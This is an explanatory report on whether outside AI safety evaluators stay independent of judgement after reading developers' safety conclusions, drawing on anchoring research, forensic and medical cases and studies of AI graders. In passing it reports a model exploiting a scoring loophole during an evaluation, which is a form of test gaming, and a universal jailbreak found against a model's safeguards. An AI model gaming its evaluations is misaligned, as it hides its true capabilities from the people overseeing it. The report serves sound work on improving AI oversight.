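# Do outside AI evaluators stay independent after seeing the developer's own safety conclusions?

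## What outside evaluators do and what they see first

Before an AI developer such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI releases a new model, its staff test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and the company publishes their findings. An external evaluator is a person or organisation outside the company that tests the same systems or reviews the company's claims about their safety. The developer has usually reached its own conclusions about a model's safety before an external evaluator starts work.

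The best-known evaluators are different kinds of organisation. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own and reviews developers' safety arguments. It names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments, and the same companies give it access to their models and free usage. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, an AI system's covert pursuit of goals its makers did not intend. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government and has counterparts elsewhere. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists nine countries and the European Union as members in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

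Outside evaluators' access varies a lot. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access an ordinary user has. A few had earlier or deeper access under confidential contracts that each developer negotiated separately. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outsiders also often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Since the autumn of 2026, Anthropic has given a METR team employee-like access, and OpenAI has signed agreements with four assessors.

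Three documents come up often in this work. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, reporting its tests and safety findings. A risk report argues for a conclusion about how much risk the developer's models pose. For example, METR (2026) reviewed the argument in one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covers the chance of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. A threat model describes, step by step, how something the system can do would lead to harm. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls these steps pathways to harm, and gives the example of a coding ability that leads to an attack on critical infrastructure. Without such a pathway, a test score means very little because nobody can tell how high a score would be alarming.

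Brundage and colleagues report that neither companies nor evaluators typically publish substantive threat models, and that developers deliberately withhold the details for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons because those details could help an attacker. An outside evaluator without their own threat model may well have to use the developer's.

### Confirming an answer and testing the question again

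The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading developers, describes three types of third-party evaluation in its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment. The evaluator can rerun the developer's tests, check whether they measure what they are supposed to, or review the reasoning that leads from the results to the safety conclusion. Robustness means examining the same safety claim with methods the evaluator has chosen, including attempts to break the safeguards. Supplementation means adding capacity the developer lacks, for example by bringing in a biosecurity specialist to help design its internal tests.

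Suppose a developer concludes from its model's answers to questions about laboratory protocols that the model cannot seriously help anyone make a biological weapon. To use the Forum's example, an evaluator confirming this conclusion would check whether the questions capture the bottleneck in weapons development and whether their difficulty is right. An evaluator testing from scratch might not use those questions at all. One alternative, described by the AI Security Institute, is a human uplift study, which compares how people perform with the AI system and with existing tools such as an internet search. If the protocol questions were a poor proxy for the real danger, an uplift study could expose that even if nobody had suspected it, whereas the confirming evaluator would have to find the flaw by reasoning about the questions.

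METR has done both kinds of work. Its October 2025 review of the methodology behind the safety testing of gpt-oss, an OpenAI model, was confirmation. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was METR's own assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, though it relied on access the four companies supplied.

Confirming a developer's conclusion is legitimate work, and an evaluator cannot do it without seeing that conclusion. Even choosing what to rerun takes some knowledge of the results, because assessors, according to the Forum, tend to pick findings that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The problem arises when a reader mistakes a successful confirmation for a second measurement. The Forum says confidence rises when several independent parties reach similar conclusions *through different methods*, and a methodology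 review does not provide that because it works within the developer's framework.

The two jobs overlap in practice. The Forum classes adversarial testing as robustness work and suggests that testers may receive documentation of known vulnerabilities so that they don't waste effort finding them again. That is sensible, but it also means that a tester who is free to choose any method can begin from the developer's own account of the system's weaknesses. The Forum lists "independence of judgment" first among the features that good assessments share. Its detailed discussion of those features covers rigour, expertise, access and security, and adds "methodological independence" for robustness work. It doesn't address what the assessor should or should not know beforehand.

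Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four AI Assurance Levels, from audits that rely heavily on information from the developer to audits that could rule out material deception by the developer. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two infeasible for now. So even a very good review in 2026 is likely to depend largely on what the developer says.

### What a developer asks of its evaluators

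OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives a developer's view of good outside evaluation. OpenAI asks evaluators to state whether a test supports the claim that a model has some capability, that a safeguard holds, or that one model outperforms another. Much of the rest is about the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and further attempts. A weak harness can make a capable model look harmless. When the AI Security Institute raised the budget in its simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text in which model use is counted), performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising.

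OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on drawing out a model's strongest performance, and asks those measuring capability to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This is good advice, and developers have a lot of useful knowledge to share. An evaluator who refused all such help would probably underestimate the model, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

The playbook also lists hazards that distort results, including contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test's answers beforehand. OpenAI does not raise the matching worry about human evaluators, who may have seen the developer's answer before making their own judgement. Those judgements can change the headline number. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, a first count of the model's successes implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours (the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete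 at a given reliability). Reviewers then excluded the runs in which the model had exploited a loophole in the scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. There is no sign that anything OpenAI had said influenced those decisions, but when human review can halve an estimate, a reviewer's prior expectations have plenty of room to affect it.

### Two kinds of independence

Public argument about whether evaluators are independent is nearly all about their incentives: who pays them, who grants them access, who their friends are and where they hope to work next. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence in these terms, asking that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories,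 rules out evaluators that are owned or governed by frontier AI companies, do other significant business with them, or accept any payment that depends on the findings.

Critics think such rules are too weak. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that the evaluators are entangled with the AI industry and with charities tied to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much of the work on AI risk. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported attacks on some evaluators over the same ties. In a sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) searched AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, for loopholes. Its checklist covers whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not jobs they left last month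 or are negotiating now. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman adds that evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be lenient, and that disclosure doesn't remove this incentive.

Even if the developers and the Forum resolved all of these serious complaints, an evaluator with no shares, job offer or friends at the company could still read two hundred pages explaining why the model is safe before starting to think about whether it is. That evaluator has independence of incentive but lacks independence of judgement, which means not having been led to the answer. A contractor on the developer's payroll has a plain conflict of interest, but can still judge independently if they test the model without knowing any earlier result. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems, and although a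 competitor is hardly a disinterested judge, it can still reach a view before reading the other company's.

The two can interact, since someone who wants to please a company will probably find its arguments more persuasive, but they need different remedies. Disclosure, divestment and waiting periods between jobs protect incentives. Protecting judgement requires controlling who learns what and when, which the rules above barely address. The AI Evaluator Forum comes closest in its letter, where it asks companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from those of company employees. That comparison is much more informative if the evaluators reached their conclusions before hearing the employees'. The rest of this report is about independence of judgement.

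### What the developer's material passes on

A system card or risk report can influence its reader in at least four ways.

The most obvious thing outside evaluators might see first is the developer's verdict, or prior conclusion, such as that the model is below the threshold or that the risk is low. It is also the easiest to withhold, since someone can remove it from the file.

It is harder to remove the developer's threat framing, which is its choice of which dangers to consider, how to divide them and what would count as evidence of each. Brundage and colleagues compared the safety policies of seven companies with four broad categories of risk. They found that the policies fully covered only information security, and partly covered misuse, unintended behaviour and harms such as emotional dependence on AI. An evaluator who uses such a policy as a checklist inherits its gaps, even if the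 evaluator disagrees with every verdict in it. The AI Security Institute seems aware of this, since it lists freedom from conflicts of interest "in choosing which risks to evaluate for" among the benefits of outside evaluation.

Developers also choose which logs, test results and model versions an evaluator sees, since they cannot hand over everything. This selection need not be dishonest. In testing GPT-5.5's safeguards, the AI Security Institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack that got the model to produce forbidden cybersecurity content across all the malicious queries OpenAI had provided. OpenAI's choice of queries clearly did not protect it from a bad result, but the result still describes the model's behaviour on OpenAI's sample of malicious requests. For cases where companies do hold back unwelcome material, Brundage and colleagues suggest random sampling of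 logs and protected channels for whistleblowers, but only at the highest levels of assurance.

Evaluators also talk with the developer during a review, which can take weeks, because the people best placed to answer their questions are the people whose work is under review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists among its evidence a draft of an internal review of the same report and responses to more than two dozen questions. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this kind of exchange, saying that reviews of a whole safety argument work best with repeated feedback between reviewers and developers. It is a good way to clear up misunderstandings, but it also means the developer can answer each objection in private before the evaluator has written it down, and a reader of the finished review may never learn that the objection existed.

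### Anchoring and learning

Anchoring happens when an answer someone has already seen shifts their later judgement more than it should as evidence. A developer's answer is usually useful evidence, because its staff have worked with the model for months and know things that no outsider could find out in three weeks. An evaluator who moves towards the developer's view after hearing it may therefore be learning from it.

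Some arithmetic helps to separate the two. Say an evaluator's own tests, taken alone, would suggest a 20 per cent chance that a model exceeds some danger threshold, and the developer has put the chance at 4 per cent. The evaluator's final judgement is then

$$J = (1-w)\times 20 + w\times 4,$$

where $w$ is the anchoring index: how far the judgement moves for each unit by which the previously seen answer moves. At $w=0$ the evaluator stays at 20 per cent, and at $w=1$ the evaluator copies the developer's 4. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are unrelated, there is a best value for $w$, which depends on how noisy each estimate is:

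$$w^{*} = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_e^2+\sigma_d^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_e^2$ and $\sigma_d^2$ are the error variances of the evaluator and the developer. If their evidence is equally good, $w^{*}$ is 0.5 and a reasonable evaluator estimates 12 per cent. If the developer's error variance is three times the evaluator's, $w^{*}$ falls to 0.25 and the reasonable estimate is 16 per cent. An evaluator in that position who says 8 per cent has a $w$ of 0.75, of which 0.25 is learning and 0.5 is anchoring.

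In a real review, nobody knows these variances, so nobody can tell how much of one evaluator's agreement with one developer is anchoring. The developer's estimate may also be biased, because a company that wants to release its model has a reason to lean towards reassurance. The evaluator should correct for that bias before giving the estimate any weight. Experimenters isolate anchoring by showing people an answer that carries no information, such as a random number. Then $w^{*}$ is zero, and any movement towards the number is anchoring.

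An evaluator who rationally learns from the developer's estimate can still mislead people who read the review. If the developer estimates 4 per cent and the evaluator's own equally good estimate is 20, the evaluator is correct to publish 12. But a minister who sees the 4 and the 12 may take them for two separate opinions and average them to 8, when the evidence supports 12. The minister has then counted the developer's estimate twice, and could have avoided this only by knowing that the evaluator's own tests had pointed to 20.

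## How knowing an earlier answer changes a later judgement

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people estimated percentages that few of them would have known, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each question, an experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of them to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true percentage was above or below that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their estimate. On the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25 per cent among people who started from 10 and 45 per cent among those who started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

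### The anchoring index

The weighted average in the previous section turns these medians into an anchoring index. Write $x$ for what people would have said without the wheel and $a$ for the number on it, so that the judgement is $J=(1-w)x+wa$. Since the wheel's number had nothing to do with the question, $x$ should be about the same in both groups, and it drops out when one group's answer is subtracted from the other's:

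$$45-25 = w\,(65-10), \qquad w=\frac{20}{55}\approx 0.36.$$

Each extra point on the wheel raised the typical answer by about 0.36 points. Because the wheel's number was random, anchoring accounts for all of that increase.

Putting $w$ back into the formula gives an $x$ of about 34 per cent, but this assumes that the low and high anchors affect answers equally. In 1995, Jacowitz and Kahneman removed the need for that assumption by adding a calibration group, who estimated the same quantities without seeing an anchor. They set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. This puts questions about very different quantities on one scale and lets an experimenter measure how far each anchor moves people's estimates from what they would otherwise have been.

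The index describes a group, so different patterns of individual behaviour can produce the same value. Everyone might move about a third of the way to the anchor, or some people might copy it while the rest ignore it. In a panel of safety evaluators, the first pattern would make every review somewhat off, while the second would make a few reviews worthless as second opinions and leave the others fine.

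Anchoring has held up well when other laboratories repeated it, unlike many famous results in psychology. In 2014 Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 from the United States and 11 from other countries (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*). To test anchoring, they gave people a number that was clearly too large or too small, then asked them to estimate quantities such as the height of Mount Everest or the number of babies born each day in the United States. They took the four questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman. Anchoring was one of the ten effects that replicated consistently, and results differed little between laboratory and online participants or between countries. The replication makes the basic effect credible, but it tested quick guesses about trivia, so it doesn't show how large the effect is among specialists.

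### Why people stay near the anchor

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move towards something more believable and stop too soon. In one version, they stop as soon as they reach the range they find plausible. Someone who considers anything from 25 to 45 per cent plausible would move up from 10 and stop at 25, or down from 65 and stop at 45. People who know less have a wider plausible range, so the starting point affects their answer more.

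People may also stay near an anchor partly because a large adjustment feels extreme. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) reached this conclusion from studies that varied how extreme an adjustment would seem, using only the last digit of each participant's phone number. An evaluator who starts from a developer's "very low risk" and has evidence for "high" might feel a similar reluctance, although nobody has tested this.

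In the 1990s psychologists including Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler offered a different explanation, selective search. To decide whether the answer could be 65 per cent, people look for facts that would fit 65 per cent, such as Africa being a big continent with a lot of countries. Those facts are still on their minds when they give their own estimate. *Anchoring effect*, a review chapter on this research, opens with a judge who has heard a prosecutor demand 34 months in prison and wonders whether 34 months would be appropriate. If selective search is right, considering that question biases the judge, because it leads the judge to look in the case file for facts that fit a 34-month sentence.

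The two accounts have different implications for a reviewer with weeks to work. Under insufficient adjustment, time should help, since the reviewer can keep adjusting and new evidence will narrow the plausible range. Under selective search, time could make things worse. Suppose a developer writes that its model fails at long tasks because it loses track of its plan. An evaluator who has read this may spend three weeks noticing every lost plan in the transcripts, when her time would have been better spent on the runs where the model recovered. She could finish with far more evidence for the developer's explanation and far more confidence in it.

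Both processes probably occur. Under the simplest version of insufficient adjustment, people who try harder should get further from the anchor. Payments did not help, which counts somewhat against that version.

If an earlier answer sways people largely because they search selectively for evidence that supports it, the natural remedy is to have them look for evidence against it, which psychologists call "consider the opposite". Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tested this in 2000 on car experts, who valued a used car after hearing a high or a low price for it. The price had less effect, though still some, on experts whom the experimenter had asked for reasons why it might be wrong. The technique also works only against an anchor that people know they have. It is much harder for an evaluator to argue against the developer's way of dividing up the problem, which doesn't look like a claim,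 than against a stated verdict of "low risk".

### Anchors that people make for themselves

People can also anchor on a number they worked out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The right answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from the result, but neither group adjusted nearly enough.

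This matters for judgements of risk, because a complex system can fail in many ways and people tend to start from the chance of a single failure. Say a risk report describes ten independent pathways to harm, each with a 2 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of them occurs is

$$1-0.98^{10}\approx 0.18,$$

or 18 per cent. A reader who has just worked through ten reassuring figures of 2 per cent will probably guess something lower. Tversky and Kahneman make the general point with nuclear reactors and human bodies, whose overall chance of failure people underestimate for this reason. Nobody has to have written down a wrong number for it to happen, and the reader could have prevented it with a calculator.

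The form of a question can also supply an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group about 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each quantity, the group named a value that they would give 9 to 1 odds of being too high, or of being too low. A second group saw the first group's median values and gave the odds themselves. Without bias they should have answered 9 to 1, but their median answer was 3 to 1, which is closer to even. The first group was overconfident, since events it gave a 10 per cent chance happened 24 per cent of the time, while the second group was too cautious. So if a company asks one evaluator "how capable is this model?" and another "how likely is it that the model is above this threshold?", the two may report different beliefs from identical evidence, even if neither has seen the company's answer.

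### The Mayfield fingerprint

Results from trivia questions may not hold for trained people doing their own jobs. The best-documented case began on 11 March 2004, when bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and circulated it for help with identification. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, reconstructs what happened. An FBI computer search returned 20 candidates. An examiner compared them with the print and concluded that it came from Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, and the head of the unit agreed.

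They were all wrong. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May and held him for 14 days, according to a follow-up review by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. The FBI withdrew the identification and apologised after the Spanish police traced the print to an Algerian man, Daoud.

The verifier and the unit head both knew the first examiner's answer before they checked it. How much this contributed to the error is still disputed. The FBI asked seven fingerprint experts to review the error, and several of them thought that knowing the first conclusion had "tainted" the later checks. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Analysts Faulted in Arrest of Portland Lawyer* (2004) summarised their finding that the first examiner was a highly respected supervisor whom the other two did not dare challenge.

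The DOJ Office of the Inspector General was more cautious. Its *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* found too little evidence to conclude that the verification procedure had biased the second examiner. He had refused an interview and left no notes, but colleagues described him as hard to sway, and he had waited for the original inked prints before deciding. But the unit head admitted that his high regard for the other two examiners had biased his own review. He also told investigators that he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since taking over the unit in 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. That could mean that the first examiners were very careful, or that the second check was catching almost no errors.

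A court had appointed an outside expert, Kenneth Moses, who also matched the print to Mayfield. The watchdog's investigators considered this significant, since Moses had no colleagues at the FBI to offend. But their argument is weaker than it looks, because Moses knew the FBI's answer. He later described the moment when "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His mistake shows that fear of contradicting a colleague cannot be the whole explanation, but we can't infer from it what he would have concluded if he hadn't known the FBI's answer.

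Several good examiners might also have made the same error independently, because as many as ten features of the Madrid print were consistent with both men's fingers in position and in the number of ridges between them. Such similarity is extraordinarily rare. The Spanish police knew the FBI's conclusion and rejected it, so knowing a prestigious laboratory's answer does not always lead others to agree with it.

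The strongest evidence of bias in the case is how the first examiner changed his own markings. Before he saw Mayfield's print, he had marked seven features of the Madrid print for the computer search. Afterwards he changed the type or position of five of them, in each case to fit Mayfield's print better. A later comparison with Daoud's finger showed that he had been right the first time about four of the five. He also charted five features that had no counterpart on Daoud's finger, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the Madrid print by itself gave little or no reason to see them. The Inspector General called this circular reasoning. It is very close to what selective search predicts, because once the examiner had a candidate, he found more and more details in a blurred image that agreed with it.

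Investigators could establish this only because the computer had kept the seven original marks. FBI rules did not require examiners to write down what they saw before comparing prints, and this examiner said he routinely ignored his earlier marks once he began comparing. An Interpol fingerprint guide recommended something close to "consider the opposite", in which an examiner inclined to count a similarity in a blurred area asks whether a difference there would have counted too. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found no sign that the FBI examiners had done this with the smallest details, where they accepted similarities and attributed differences to distortion.

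### Five examiners and their own old cases

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) used the Mayfield affair as a false story to test five fingerprint examiners, who had 17 years' experience on average. For each examiner, the researchers found a pair of prints from a real case that he or she had declared a match in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then gave each examiner his or her own old pair, described it as the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, and asked for an opinion. The examiners had agreed months earlier to a covert test at some point in the next year, but they believed this was ordinary work. They had unlimited time and their usual equipment, and were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints.

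One examiner called the pair a match again. Three now said it was definitely not a match, and one said there was not enough information to decide.

Five people is a tiny sample, and the study had no group that judged old pairs again without the story. Some of the reversals could be ordinary inconsistency, but inconsistency alone is a poor explanation for the result. According to Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013), examiners who see the same fingerprint evidence twice reach a different conclusion about 10 per cent of the time. At that rate, the chance of four or more reversals among five examiners is about 1 in 2,000. These pairs may have been harder than average, but even at a reversal rate of 30 per cent, the chance would be only about 3 per cent.

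The story was also strong evidence, if true, because someone who learns on good authority that a match was a mistake has strong reason to believe there is no match. But the examiners wrongly reported a belief based on the story as though it were a finding about the prints. A court that heard both the story and the examiner's opinion would have counted the same evidence twice, as the minister did with the developer's estimate in the previous section.

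Dror and colleagues had earlier run laboratory studies in which an emotional story made students more likely to see matches between unclear prints. The story had minimal effect when the prints plainly matched or plainly didn't. Knowing a colleague's answer can also make experts more cautious. In a later test, 28 fingerprint specialists who saw another examiner's conclusions before making six comparisons were more reluctant to declare a match. They made 4 errors, against 46 by medical students with no fingerprint training. Specialists who knew about the Mayfield case had good reason to fear a false match, so the direction of the bias probably depends on which mistake a profession fears most.

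### Auditors and grant reviewers

Financial auditors check figures that a company has already prepared, much as an evaluator confirms a developer's claims. In 1982 William Kinney and Wilfred Uecker showed practising auditors a company's unaudited figures and asked what range of values they would accept without investigating. The ranges shifted towards the figures the auditors had seen, so those figures affected what the auditors would check. An evaluator deciding which of a developer's tests to rerun makes a similar choice, and may never examine an error that looks normal at that stage.

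For *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* (2019), Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues recruited 277 faculty members at seven American medical schools to score research grant proposals. Each reviewer first gave a score alone, then saw scores that the researchers had made up and attributed to other reviewers, and could then revise their own. Very highly cited reviewers revised 24 per cent less often than the rest, and women revised 13 per cent more often than men. Reviewers seldom raised very low initial scores.

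Some of this movement was reasonable, because the reviewers thought the scores came from real experts, whose opinions deserve some weight. The design preserved each reviewer's original score, so the researchers could see who had changed theirs. The differences in how much reviewers moved are harder to justify, because everyone was responding to the same kind of anonymous score. If the pattern held for AI evaluation, the influence of a developer's conclusion would depend partly on who reviewed it.

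### Radiologists with a wrong suggestion

Mammogram readers classify each image on the standard BI-RADS scale, which runs from clearly normal to very likely cancer. In 2023 Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, which gave the readers reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

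The inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones.

This large gap doesn't measure anchoring alone. The suggestion was right for 28 of the 40 images, or 70 per cent, so it deserved considerable weight. The design also compares right suggestions with wrong ones. Right suggestions presumably raised scores and wrong ones lowered them, but without unaided readings of the same images we can't tell how much of the gap came from each. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the AI system was simulated, so the figures are limited evidence about a tool in daily use.

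*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is a smaller study that does include the unaided comparison. Nine readers each looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI findings and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the most reassuring rating in 19 of 30 readings without the AI findings and 7 of 30 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

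Experience therefore helped in both studies, but it gave complete protection only in the aneurysm study and clearly fell short of that in the BI-RADS study. I would not put much weight on the zero in the aneurysm study, which had only 30 readings per group. The tasks also differed, because a false mark on a scan points to one spot that an expert can inspect, whereas a BI-RADS category sums up a whole image.

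RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the mammogram study, reported some of Dratsch's ideas for reducing the bias: showing readers how confident the system is in each output, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. These ideas are sensible, but the Dratsch experiment did not test them. Tversky and Kahneman found that a reward for accuracy made no difference, which gives some reason to doubt that accountability would help.

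### AI graders

Evaluators increasingly use language models as judges, because nobody can score many thousands of model outputs by hand. The text a judge receives can easily include an earlier score, for instance when one system passes its records to another. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of including one in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*.

The researchers had eight models score 20 texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the answer and the marking guide. In another, it also said that the answer was a revision. In a third, it included the revision note, an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers had drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99. Each text stayed the same across conditions. The researchers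 made repeated calls at each of four settings of the models' randomness, for a total of 192,000 attempted evaluations, of which 185,271 gave a usable score.

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw the full record with the prior score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's barely changed. Small shifts near a pass mark can change many decisions. The share of answers that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1.

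The effect of seeing a prior score also differed between tasks. In one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no record of a prior score and 4.36 with one, and it hardly mattered whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summarisation task, the score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score, close to the 0.36 in the wheel experiment. When Kapetanovic and colleagues added an instruction to disregard prior scores, the slope fell to almost exactly zero, but the gap between graders with and without the record was still 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 before. Requiring step-by-step analysis before scoring widened the gap to 0.63.

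This exposes a flaw in the anchoring index, which measures only how much the judgement changes when the earlier answer changes. An experimenter who varied only the prior score would have found $w\approx 0$ after the warning and concluded that the warning had worked, even though the grader still marked the text down whenever the record was present, whatever score it contained. Detecting this effect requires a group of judges who saw no earlier answer, like Jacowitz and Kahneman's calibration group. A safety evaluator could similarly respond to the mere fact that a developer has declared a model safe, and give the same answer whether the stated risk was 1 per cent or 4 per cent.

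Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 real, human-labelled messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for prohibited content. The original classifier had got 222 wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 11.3 per cent of these errors when it saw the record with the wrong label, and 21.6 per cent when it judged the messages without it. For the other 219 messages, the researchers supplied a wrong label themselves, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 per cent. Here the warning seemed to work, with accuracy at 74.4 per cent whether or not the wrong label was there. Since the same warning to the same model left the bias intact in another task, an evaluator who relies on such a warning would have to test it on the task at hand.

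A few features of the study limit what evaluators can learn from it. The scoring experiment used only failing prior scores, whereas a developer normally supplies a reassuring verdict. In the message experiment, some of the wrong labels were reassuring because they called a non-compliant message compliant, but the researchers give only combined figures for all the wrong labels. The third condition added an attempt number along with the score, and the researchers say they can't separate the effects of the two. The graders could not have known that the scores were random, so it was not unreasonable to give them some weight. All eight graders are well behind the best models of late 2026, and the differences among them followed no obvious pattern. In the Llama family, for example, the smallest model was affected the most and the middle one was affected the least.

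Prior scores are one of several irrelevant details that can shift an AI grader's judgement. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists the order of the marking criteria, the labels used for the scores, and the score attached to a reference answer. A scored reference answer resembles a developer's worked example of a "safe" response. The fix can be simple for an AI grader, because whoever writes the prompt can leave out the earlier score, but a human evaluator who has read a system card can't choose to forget it.

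### Applying this to safety evaluators

None of these experiments tested AI safety evaluators, so their numbers should not be used in calculations about METR or the AI Security Institute. For example, the $w$ of 0.36 in the wheel-of-fortune experiment is no basis for assuming the same value in a risk review. However, the pattern of where anchoring is strong and where it is weak seems likely to carry over.

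Knowing an earlier answer has less effect when the evidence is clear. In the student experiments, the misleading story did little to change judgements of clear fingerprints. Among the AI graders' tasks, the effect was smallest in code review, with an average fall of 0.05 points against about 0.3 in the other three categories. Much safety testing also has clear results, such as whether a jailbreak produces the forbidden content. I expect a developer's conclusions to have little effect on whether an attack succeeds, though they may affect which attacks a tester thinks of trying.

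Anchoring should be stronger where evaluators have to interpret evidence. They have to decide whether a model's strange behaviour was deliberate deception or a confused attempt to help, whether a run that exploited a loophole should count as a success, and whether mixed results add up to "low risk". These judgements resemble reading a smudged fingerprint or assigning a BI-RADS category, but radiologists eventually get a biopsy result and AI evaluators have no equivalent. If a model's true chance of causing a catastrophe is 2 per cent and an evaluator says 0.5 per cent, no later event is likely to correct her.

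Some features of safety evaluation work against anchoring. Evaluators usually work in teams over days or weeks, can run new tests, and publish reasons that critics will attack. They also gain reputation by finding something the developer missed, whereas a verifier at the FBI gained nothing by disagreeing with a supervisor and faced an awkward meeting. An evaluator eager to show independence might overcorrect and discount a developer's sound argument. Her judgement would not be independent then either, because the developer's answer would still be determining it.

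The biggest difference is that a developer gives reasons for its verdict, whereas the wheel gave none and the mammogram suggestions were only categories. Reasons help because an evaluator can check them and reject the bad ones, but they also provide material for selective search. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that generative AI increases automation bias because fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the output deserves, and notes that the studies it found had not tested this directly. The same concern applies to a long, well-written risk report, with equally little evidence.

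A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could use old cases, since nobody should plant false risk estimates in a live review. They would remove the developer's risk estimate, then give one group of evaluators an estimate of 4 per cent, another an estimate of 20 per cent, and a third no estimate. Comparing the first two groups would give the anchoring index, and comparing them with the third would show whether seeing any estimate affects the evaluators' judgement. The evaluators would have to not recognise the cases, and the researchers would have to tell them afterwards that the estimates were false.

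Finding enough evaluators would be harder. If $w$ were 0.36, the average judgements of the groups shown the two estimates would differ by about 6 percentage points. If individual judgements had a standard deviation of 15 points, the experiment would need roughly 105 people in each of those groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. The field may not have that many experienced reviewers available. The experiment would need far fewer people if each judged several cases, with the estimates assigned at random. Thirty evaluators judging eight cases each could probably produce a usable answer.

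## How a developer's list of dangers narrows the search

An evaluator can reject every number in a developer's risk report and still reach a similar conclusion, because the developer chose which dangers to assess. Suppose a developer names four ways its model could cause a catastrophe and gives each a 1 per cent chance. An evaluator ignores those figures, tests all four pathways and gives each a 2 per cent chance. If the pathways are independent, the total chance of a catastrophe is about 4 per cent by the developer's estimates and about 8 per cent by the evaluator's.

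Her anchoring index is zero, since she would have said 2 per cent whatever the developer had written. But suppose there are three more pathways that neither of them has thought of, each with a 3 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of the seven occurs is

$$1-0.98^{4}\times 0.97^{3}\approx 0.16,$$

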